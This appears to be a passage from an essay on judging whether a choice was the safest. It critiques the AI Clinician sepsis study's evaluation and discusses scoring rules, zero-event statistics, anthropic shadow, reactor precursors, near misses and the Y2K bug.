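*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to show by these methods that a machine's decisions are safer than people's. Sepsis is an infection that makes the patient's organs fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. The paper presents a system that recommends doses of both.

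The researchers developed the system, called the AI Clinician, from the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states according to 48 measurements, such as age and vital signs. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. They then used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the rule with the highest long-run reward. The reward was +100 if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They tested the resulting rule on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals.

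One of the researchers' main findings was that the death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended. They subtracted the recommended dose from the actual dose, averaged the difference over each patient's stay and plotted the death rate against that average. The curve was U-shaped, with its lowest point near zero.

The researchers also used a form of off-policy evaluation. On the scale from −100 to +100, it gave the doctors' decisions an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. If the second figure is right, at most about 8 per cent of patients would have died under the AI Clinician's decisions, compared with the 16 per cent who did die in hospital. That would be a surprisingly large improvement, since the researchers noted that attempts to reduce deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. An Imperial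 College London news release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, announced that the system "matched or was better than" the doctors' decision 98 per cent of the time. But this comparison relied on estimated outcomes, because no doctor had treated anyone on the system's advice.

In a paper published some months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had found a serious problem with the U-shaped curve. They trained a similar system on the same Boston database and got the same kind of curve. They then drew the curve for a rule that picks doses at random and for a rule that never treats anyone. These curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

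The rule of never treating anyone produced its curve because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often. The patients whose treatment "matches" the rule are therefore the healthiest ones. The other rules produced similar curves because of how the researchers had grouped the doses. Most of the dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses, so most recommendations were close to zero on the graph.

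The researchers who built the AI Clinician grouped doses in the same way. Gottesman and colleagues showed that a useless rule can produce the same pattern, though they did not test the published system. The finding that deaths were lowest where doses matched the system's recommendations is therefore very weak evidence that the recommended doses were safer.

Off-policy evaluation is meant to correct for who received which treatment, but Gottesman and colleagues found that it used very little of the data. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment their system recommended throughout. Those patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Under one of the estimators, never treating anyone seemed to be the best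 rule, because the only patients left in the calculation were those who had needed neither treatment.

To avoid discarding so many patients, the AI Clinician's creators had the system follow its own recommendation 99 per cent of the time in their evaluation and choose among the other 24 actions in the remaining 1 per cent. This gives every patient some weight, but often a negligible one. If the 1 per cent is split evenly among those actions, each disagreement between the doctor and the system makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement at that step would, other things being equal.

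In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter et al. (2019) tried to reproduce the AI Clinician work and reported that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter et al. had used their own model and only 5,366 patients. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy scores well because the method considers only the healthiest patients, but denied that this bias explained their own result, since the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them.

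This reply shows that the AI Clinician did not score well simply by withholding drugs. But it also concedes that the method can give a dangerous rule a high score because of which patients remain in the analysis, and other kinds of selection could favour a rule that prescribes more. The evidence of overlap is only partly reassuring. Doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which is enough to learn something about a single step, but few patients would receive a whole series of such uncommon treatments.

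Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model of patients predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, compared with an actual rate of 22.5 per cent. But the simulated patients in that test received the doctors' treatments, so the match is little evidence of how patients would fare under the AI Clinician's treatments.

The same reply called the system "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses and said that it needed testing on new patients. Other researchers were more pessimistic about using old records. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) did not use off-policy evaluation, partly because a policy of never treating critically ill patients could score very well.

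Later work on the AI Clinician has mostly examined whether doctors find its advice acceptable. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment. In a study called XP1, the system ran in "shadow mode", with off-duty doctors seeing its advice on anonymized patient data. The next study was to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units, according to the registration in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists outcomes including whether doctors find the suggested dose appropriate and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it.

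Those questions can help catch a dangerous recommendation, but they are a poor test of the original claim because a system that improves on doctors' decisions must sometimes disagree with them. The experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026) studied how AI advice changes critical care physicians' choices. It used experts' ratings to define the optimal treatment and estimated the value of the AI's recommendations from past records. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (May 2026), still describes the evidence on AI-guided fluids as mostly retrospective. None of these studies makes the comparison needed to check the 2018 claim, which is between deaths among patients randomly assigned to the AI Clinician's doses and deaths among those assigned to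 ordinary care.

Following new patients isn't enough without random assignment. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a different system, which warns doctors that a patient may have sepsis. When doctors acted on a warning within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. The researchers followed patients as they were treated, but the doctors chose which warnings to act on, possibly for reasons missing from the records.

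Gottesman and colleagues recommend using hospital records to evaluate rules that differ only slightly from what doctors already do, since "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". A hospital could use its records to check the claim that a small change in dosing is safer, provided that doctors already vary their doses for reasons that appear in the records. To check such a claim about a radically new rule, someone has to try the rule.

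### Forecasts about options nobody takes

A decision-maker can also ask for forecasts before choosing. A forecaster might say that keeping a pump running risks 4 injuries per thousand decisions and that stopping it risks 6, and the company could later pay the forecaster according to the forecast's accuracy. A formula for such payments is called a scoring rule. It is strictly proper if forecasters can get the highest expected score only by reporting what they believe. Strictly proper rules work well for the weather, because a forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains. But a forecast about pumps may determine which option the company chooses, and the company then sees only that option's outcome.

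*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward a lie. A company will invest in whichever of solar or wind energy seems more likely to make a profit. Current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to be asked agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays experts for improving the forecast for the option it takes.

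If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert did not improve the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely says that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to gain 2/9 of a point under a common scoring rule, and the company never discovers the lie about wind. An expert who exaggerates the danger of a rejected safety option avoids discovery in the same way.

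As Chen and colleagues recount, Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a decision-maker who chooses without randomness can't give a single expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Chen and colleagues extended this to markets in which many experts revise a shared forecast. They require a scoring system in which only honesty maximizes an expert's expected score, and in which that expected score doesn't depend on how the decision-maker chooses. They proved that such a system exists if and only if every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are.

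To see why the condition is necessary, suppose two experts disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen. They have the same expectations about everything the decision-maker will observe, so any given report would earn them the same expected score, and the report that is best for one is best for the other. But their beliefs about that option differ, so the report can't be honest for both.

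To see why the condition is sufficient, take any strictly proper scoring rule and divide the score by the probability of the option chosen:

payment = score for the chosen option's forecast / probability of choosing that option

An option with a 1 per cent chance of being chosen is scored only 1 per cent of the time, but its score is then multiplied by 100. These effects cancel, so the expert expects the same total as if the company had tried every option and scored every forecast. The pump table uses the same weights.

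The theorem has limits. With a single expert, the decision-maker can give an option no chance of being chosen after certain exceptional forecasts, though Chen and colleagues doubt that this would be useful in practice. The theorem also assumes that experts care only about the expected score for the forecast they are making, not about which option is chosen. A plant manager whose bonus depends on production would not meet this assumption. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that experts need not know the exact probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every option has some chance.

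One objection is that nobody should choose at random among options if some seem dangerous. A hospital can't keep its forecasters honest by giving patients a drug it expects to kill them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker's promise to risk bad options may not be credible. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises a related objection, that the method requires people to choose options they expect to be worse.

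One reply is that the theorem sets no minimum probability, so the decision-maker can choose the best option with a probability as close to 100 per cent as they like. If plants stopped 1 per cent of their vibrating pumps at random and ran the rest, and the forecasts of 4 and 6 were right, the expected number of injuries per thousand decisions would rise from 4 to 4.02. That seems a small increase to accept in order to learn whether the forecasts are any good. Random choice would be much harder to defend if one option were a drug expected to kill half of those who take it, since giving it to 1 per cent of patients would kill about five in every thousand.

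Small probabilities also make learning slow. A thousand decisions would include about 10 random stops and probably no injuries from them, so even a perfectly run lottery provides little information when outcomes are too rare to count. The expert's payment would be erratic too, because the occasional score would be a hundred times its normal size.

Another reply is to use a lottery only when the options seem about equally safe, as many medical trials do. This adds little expected harm and provides overlap in the cases where people are most unsure. But it doesn't satisfy the theorem, since an option that looks dangerous still has no chance of being chosen. An expert could keep an option out of the lottery by exaggerating its danger, and nobody would test the forecast.

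In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that organizations that use betting markets to decide on changes should randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes they would otherwise adopt. They can then find out whether the changes they favour are better than carrying on as before, without ever having to adopt a change they think harmful. But they learn nothing about the changes they would have rejected anyway, so they cannot check a claim that all of those were more dangerous.

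Decision-makers can also get good advice without a lottery. Chen and colleagues suggest asking one expert to recommend an option and paying the expert a share of the resulting profit. A plant could similarly pay an adviser a bonus that falls with every injury. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers a method for two or more forecasters in which one's gain is another's loss. If each forecaster responds in the best way to the others, the option with the best forecast will be the right one given what the forecasters know, so the decision-maker can take it. Both methods reward people for steering the decision-maker to the best option, but they don't show what would have happened under the rejected ones. An inspector who later doubts that stopping the pump would have led to 6 injuries per thousand therefore has no observed outcome to check that number against.

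## What years without a disaster show

When disasters are rare, an inspector may find no bad outcomes under any option. People who defend a decision then often point to a clean record, such as a plant's twenty years without a fatal accident or the world's 81 years without a nuclear war. Such a record limits how dangerous the chosen policy can plausibly have been.

Suppose that an accident has the same probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions. The chance of having none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is the solution of

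(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urge surgeons to remember it when they read about a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death still can't exclude a death rate of 3 per cent. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. With only 10 cases, it gives an upper limit of 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

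Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as one trial, the rule of three gives a ceiling on the annual risk of 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent (the exact figure is 3.6). A constant risk of 3 per cent a year falls below that ceiling, yet it would make a nuclear war more likely than not within 23 years. A world with that risk would still have had about an 8 per cent chance of getting through all 81 years without one.

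The real risk has presumably varied, and was probably higher in crisis years such as 1962. The record then limits only the combined risk across all the years. If the chance of war had been 50 per cent in 1962 and 2.8 per cent in each of the other 80 years, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one would still have been about 5 per cent.

Calling a policy the safest requires comparing it with another, and a record with no disasters is much less useful for that comparison. Suppose governments could have followed either of two nuclear policies, one ten times as risky as the other.

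| Annual risk of war under the two policies | Chance of 81 clean years, riskier policy | Chance of 81 clean years, safer policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% and 0.36% | 5% | 75% | 15 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 44% | 92% | 2.1 |
| 0.5% and 0.05% | 67% | 96% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 92% | 99% | 1.1 |

The record is a good check only near the ceiling. In the third row, two worlds that each tried one of the policies would probably both get through 81 years without a war. But over the next century, the probability of war would be 39 per cent under the riskier policy and 5 per cent under the safer one.

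Checking such a claim is harder in reality than in the table, because we can observe only one world, and it has no record of how the policies governments rejected would have turned out. Someone who says that nuclear deterrence was safer than disarmament needs evidence about what disarmament would have led to, and 81 years of deterrence don't provide it.

A ceiling mostly reflects how often people have tried an option, so it is a poor basis for comparing options. Suppose a company has kept vibrating pumps running 3,000 times and stopped them 30 times, all without an injury. The ceiling is 0.1 per cent for running on and 10 per cent for stopping, but neither record gives any reason to think that stopping is more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers who use the rule of three to compare interventions can reach incoherent assessments. *The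 Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that cautious upper bounds may backfire in later decision calculations. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and so recommends combining the record with everything else people know about the risk.

### Testing for failures that almost never happen

Engineers can sometimes lengthen a clean record by testing, but the most dangerous failures would require far more testing than is practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114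 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another way to avoid the long test is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only if at least two go wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. Engineers can measure how often each version fails, but they also need evidence that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. If two instead failed together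 once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for a century and would probably not see it happen.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments like this can show that the independence assumption is false for fairly unreliable software, but never that it is true for extremely reliable software.

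Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test should make someone believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will survive a further time *t* after running for time *t₀* without failure is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give even odds of another thousand, and 81 years without nuclear war would give even odds of another 81. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to get even odds of another billion.

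But few engineers start with no opinion. They may know that the design is simple, that it makes only small changes to one with a good history, or that somebody has proved part of it correct. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such evidence adds support, but they don't think it makes up for the lack of testing. To have even odds, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system will run for a million hours without failing, someone essentially has to believe in those odds before the test. A developer's good history is seldom strong enough to justify that belief. With no other information, *n* successes in *n* projects give the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the new system falls short.

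Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that these limits still held, though no single number applied to every system. Faster computers had made it possible to run far more simulated tests, but engineers then had to worry whether the simulated conditions were right and whether the software that checked the results could be trusted.

They also argued that good design practice is evidence that a program has no dangerous faults, not that it fails at some particular low rate. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure, from the design, that a program has no dangerous faults, and expects it to fail about once in 10,000 hours if it has any. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the engineer should be 96 per cent sure. Most of that confidence comes from the design, so anyone checking a claim that such a program is the safest available should examine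 the reasons for the 90 per cent at least as closely as the test log.

### Does it matter that only survivors can look back?

People who study clean records may also have a biased sample. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would have been good evidence. An inspector who wants to know whether running damaged pumps is safe should likewise include plants that have been destroyed, not just those still standing.

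Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that humanity as a whole faces this problem when it estimates the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions:

1. People can study Earth's past only if no earlier catastrophe put an end to the human line.
2. The deadlier a kind of catastrophe is, the less likely it is that anyone will be left to study a past that contains one.
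3. So the pasts that people can study contain fewer such catastrophes, on average, than the true rate would produce.
4. So people who estimate the rate from their own past will tend to set it too low.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in each million years and leaves humanity a 10 per cent chance of survival. Among 1,100 planets facing this risk, 550 would have an eruption in a million years, and people would survive on 55 of those. People would also survive on the 550 planets without an eruption, so only 55 of the 605 planets with survivors, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival shrinks, and they conclude that the historical record is no guide to the likelihood of an event that would be sure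 to kill everyone. They think the problem is smaller where scientists have evidence from outside Earth's history, such as surveys of asteroids.

If they are right, the 81 years since 1945 might be even weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three suggests. *A Pin and a Balloon* includes nuclear war among the dangers that people may have underestimated for this reason.

Thomas accepts premise 3, that survivors should expect an unusually quiet past, but denies that premise 4 follows. To see why, suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where a volcano erupts in half of all periods, and 100,000 calmer ones, where it erupts in one in eleven. On both kinds, life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption.

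| After eleven periods | Dangerous planets | Calmer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that still have life | 139 | 39,100 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,860 |

Survivors on the dangerous planets see about one eruption in eleven periods, although the true rate there is one in two. But there are very few such survivors, so someone who finds one eruption in the last eleven periods is about 70 times as likely to be on a calmer planet as on a dangerous one. That person is right to estimate the rate at one in eleven.

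The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect this ratio. For both kinds of planet, the chance of having exactly one eruption and surviving it is the chance of exactly one eruption multiplied by 10 per cent, so the 10 per cent cancels. Thomas proves the same result for any number of eruptions. Once that number is fixed, the chance that none was fatal doesn't depend on how often eruptions tend to happen. This also holds for the general formula in Ćirković and colleagues' own paper, because its survival term doesn't contain the eruption rate.

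The disagreement is about whether survival is itself evidence. If we take survival for granted, we compare 54 out of 139 survivors on dangerous planets (39 per cent) with 3,860 out of 39,100 on the other kind (10 per cent), and the dangerous kind looks about four times as likely. Thomas calls this neglect of the base rate, because it ignores how seldom life lasts eleven periods on a dangerous planet.

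Thomas argues that survival is evidence about the rate of eruptions even for people who could never have observed anything else. In Thomas's example, a Martian named Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have discovered that Earth's people had died out, so their survival is evidence for her. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. His only extra knowledge is that he is Jack, which is equally likely whatever the rate of eruptions, so he and Jill should give the same estimate of that rate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* gives a simpler version of the case, in which the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes but adds nothing to what the historical record already shows.

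The most disputable step in Thomas's argument is the assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas expects this to be controversial, and it conflicts with some theories about how people should reason from their own existence. But rejecting it would make ordinary estimates from coin tosses depend on how many people each result would bring into existence, which is hard to accept. Thomas seems to have the better argument, so the ceiling of 3.7 per cent holds even for a nuclear war that would have killed everyone. Survivorship bias is less of a concern for wars that would have left people to record them.

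### Near misses as extra evidence

A plant that has never had a serious accident has usually had many smaller failures. Some are near misses, which could have become disasters. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can reveal differences between plants with identical accident records.

Since 1979, analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident precursor programme have taken failures that happened and calculated the probability that each would have led to severe damage to the reactor core. They use an event tree, a diagram that branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and assign estimated probabilities to the remaining branches.

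*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, by Vanden Heuvel, Cletcher and colleagues, uses the example of a broken high-pressure injection system, which is supposed to pump water into the reactor if a leak drains its coolant. To illustrate the calculation with invented probabilities, suppose inspectors discover that the system has been broken for a month.

| Branch | Usual probability | With injection known to be broken |
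|---|---|---|
| A small leak starts during the month | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| High-pressure injection fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Operators fail to cool the core another way | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| All three happen, and the core is damaged | 5 in a billion | 5 in a million |

The programme counts an event as a precursor if this final probability is at least 1 in a million, so the broken system qualifies even though no leak occurred. The commission now calls a precursor "significant" if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000. The commission later applied the method to the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

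People looking back after an accident nearly always find earlier warnings, but they seldom count the similar warnings that no accident followed. The programme avoids this bias by screening a whole year's reports, regardless of what happened next. For 1993 the database held 1,472 reports. A computer search selected 650, and the commission added 39 events from other sources. Engineers judged 68 reports potentially significant, then rejected 28 and set aside 19 as impractical to analyse. They identified 16 precursors in the end, including clogged strainers in a reactor's emergency water supply.

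Suppose two companies have each run reactors for 200 reactor-years without damaging a core. One has had 40 precursors and the other 4, each with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage. The first company has probably been running about ten times the risk, which an inspector could not have learned from the accident records.

The comparison is only as reliable as the probabilities and the reporting. Nobody has observed enough core damage to check the final figures directly. The 1993 total was lower than in earlier years partly because analysts had begun to give plants credit for more backup equipment and recovery measures, which pushed some events below the threshold. A fall in the number of precursors may therefore reflect a change of method. The total also depends on what analysts could model, since they set aside 19 reports and counted only 16 precursors.

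### When people take a near miss as good news

People who live through a near miss often draw the opposite lesson from the one an event tree would suggest. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants apparently judged the result more than the decision. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and ratings after a failure differed significantly from both.

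Further experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. In one of them, all participants read the same data about failures, and Dillon and Tinsley's supplement shows that only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

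It can be reasonable to lower the estimate somewhat after an escape. Suppose someone thinks the risk of failure is equally likely to be 10 or 40 per cent, which averages 25. After one escape, the lower figure becomes more likely, by 60 to 40, and the average falls only slightly, to 22 per cent. If people already know the risk exactly, an escape shouldn't change their estimate at all. Many near misses should raise the estimate, because they show that a safety system failed.

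How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin which found that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, presented participants with a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read about no near miss or about one with vivid signs of harm. General willingness to take risks was the same in every group, but reading about a harmless near miss made participants more optimistic.

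These experiments measure choices about imagined missions and storms, and real behaviour may differ. PreventionWeb describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina after many residents had evacuated. The researchers found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached, and the earlier evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions. The experiments are still a good reason not to treat a manager's growing confidence as evidence of safety, since it may come from a series of lucky escapes.

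### Resilience or luck?

A near miss shows resilience if a safeguard stopped the disaster and would probably do so again, and luck if the disaster didn't happen for reasons unrelated to anyone's precautions. The reactor with the broken injection system avoided a leak by luck, because the plant's emergency equipment did nothing to prevent one that month. Foam had broken off shuttle fuel tanks on flights before Columbia's last one, and those crews came home, but no safeguard had kept the foam away from the wings. Sometimes there was no real danger, as some people say of the year 2000 computer bug.

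If a leak had occurred and the injection system had worked, the plant would have shown some resilience, because core damage would have required both the injection system and the operators to fail, which had a probability of 1 in 20,000. If the injection system had failed and the operators had saved the core, the plant would have been relying on its last safeguard, which had a 1 in 20 chance of failing.

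A single success is also weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. Operators who fail 1 time in 20 have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding on a given occasion, and those who fail half the time have a 50 per cent chance, so one success favours the better operators by less than two to one. But a plant can test its safeguards far more often than it has leaks. By the rule of three, 300 successful drills would put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the operators' failure rate, provided that the drills resemble a real emergency.

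Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives a much lower estimated disaster rate than anyone could establish by waiting for disasters. The estimate is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, the same assumption that Butler and Finelli distrusted for redundant programs that vote on an output. An earthquake that cracks a pipe may also disable the pumps and injure the operators, and drills that test each safeguard separately would not reveal that risk.

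## Telling an averted disaster from a false alarm

When nothing bad happens after an expensive precaution, the precaution may have worked, or there may never have been a threat. Suppose the plant manager had stopped the plant after all, a crew had changed the pump, and the next month had passed without a leak. The manager would say the new pump had prevented a leak, and a critic would say the old one would have lasted. We would expect no leak in either case, so we can't tell from the quiet month who is right.

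An inspector can test the two parts of the manager's claim separately. The first is that the threat was real, meaning that something, such as a cracked bearing, could well have caused serious harm. The second is that the action prevented that harm and nothing else would have. The manager could be right about the bearing but wrong about the repair, for example if an automatic cut-out would have shut the pump down before it leaked.

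| Where to look | If the precaution averted a disaster | If there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Similar places that took no precaution | Serious harm | No harm |
| Faults found during the work | Some dangerous ones | None, or only harmless ones |
| Places where the precaution was incomplete | Some failures | No failures |
| Places that made more or less effort | Less harm where people did more | No difference |

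Faults found during the work are evidence that the threat was real, but not that the work averted a disaster. Comparisons with places that did less can support both conclusions, if those places faced the same danger and nobody else was protecting them.

Such a comparison clearly shows that the swine flu scare of 1976 was a false alarm. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. About 40 million had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine can't be what stopped it, because swine flu did not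 reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even though most Americans and nearly everyone abroad had not been vaccinated.

Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was an over-reaction. Until then, a new strain of flu had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. A precaution can therefore prove unnecessary and still have been the safest choice on the evidence available at the time. It is less clear whether this decision was the safest choice, because one scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned. The advisory committee never properly discussed that option, though the official in charge thought that distributing the vaccine after the flu returned would take too long.

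### The year 2000 computer bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies paid programmers to find and fix these errors before they caused power cuts, bank failures or worse. American organizations spent about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion. On 1 January 2000 hardly anything serious happened.

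The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, calls the year 2000 bug a near miss in which hard work averted disaster. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on it was wasted. Neither is a neutral judge, since Thomas led a consulting firm's year 2000 services and Quiggin had published sceptical newspaper articles in 1999. Quiggin also points out that people who recommended repairing everything were unlikely to be blamed, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

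Engineers could test whether the Y2K threat was real by setting an unrepaired system's clock forward and watching what happened at midnight. This gave them the unusual advantage of seeing the outcome of doing nothing before deciding whether to repair the system. When Chrysler tried this at one of its plants in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers failed to recognize the date and shut down the reactor. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering control, and Visa found that about a tenth of card terminals could not handle cards expiring in 2000.

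These tests prove that some systems would have failed, but not that society would have collapsed. A reactor that shuts itself down leaves people short of electricity, but it is much less dangerous than one that runs out of control. Faults were also rare in the equipment that had caused the most alarm. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10 per cent used dates and 4 per cent of those had a problem, or about three controllers.

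In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, which are built into machines such as lifts, would fail. The Senate committee reports that tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001 per cent. If each of the 7 billion embedded systems thought to exist in 1996 had contained one chip, the forecast would have fallen from at least 140 million failures to 70,000.

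The failures that occurred are better evidence that repairs worked. Some shops had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software, CyberCash, and their customers' cards showed duplicate charges. Comparing these shops with those that had upgraded is close to ideal, because they used the same product and differed in whether they had updated it. The comparison shows that the fault was real and the upgrade stopped it, though the harm was only a billing error.

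A missed fault could also do serious harm. In Britain, a program used by nine hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some should have been offered further testing but were told they did not need it. But some failures resulted from the precautions themselves. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair.

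Quiggin's case that the effort was excessive rests mainly on places that did little. Italy's official year 2000 committee did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. That November, the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The warning was specific enough to check, and it turned out to be wrong. Many small businesses and schools that had not prepared also had few problems. Quiggin concludes that most organizations could have used a policy of "fix on failure", checking only critical systems in advance and repairing the others when they broke.

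Quiggin also argues that people could have known this by early 1999. A device that depended on the right date would already have failed whenever someone changed its battery and reset its clock. The consultancy Gartner had forecast 35 per cent of failures for 1999, when many organizations' accounts moved into the 2000 financial year. Since nobody reported a critical failure that year, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That estimate is reasonable but imprecise, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, no failures in 1999 would be compatible with an average of up to about three that year, and so with five or six in 2000.

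### Were the unprepared countries really unprotected?

Defenders of the spending reply that countries that did little benefited from work done elsewhere. As The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out, software companies sent out corrections worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. Suppose every country starts with 100 dangerous faults and suppliers' updates remove 95 of them everywhere. A careful country then fixes four of the remaining five, while a careless one fixes none. Comparing the two countries would suggest that precautions removed only four faults, when in the careful country they removed 99, including the 95 removed by the updates.

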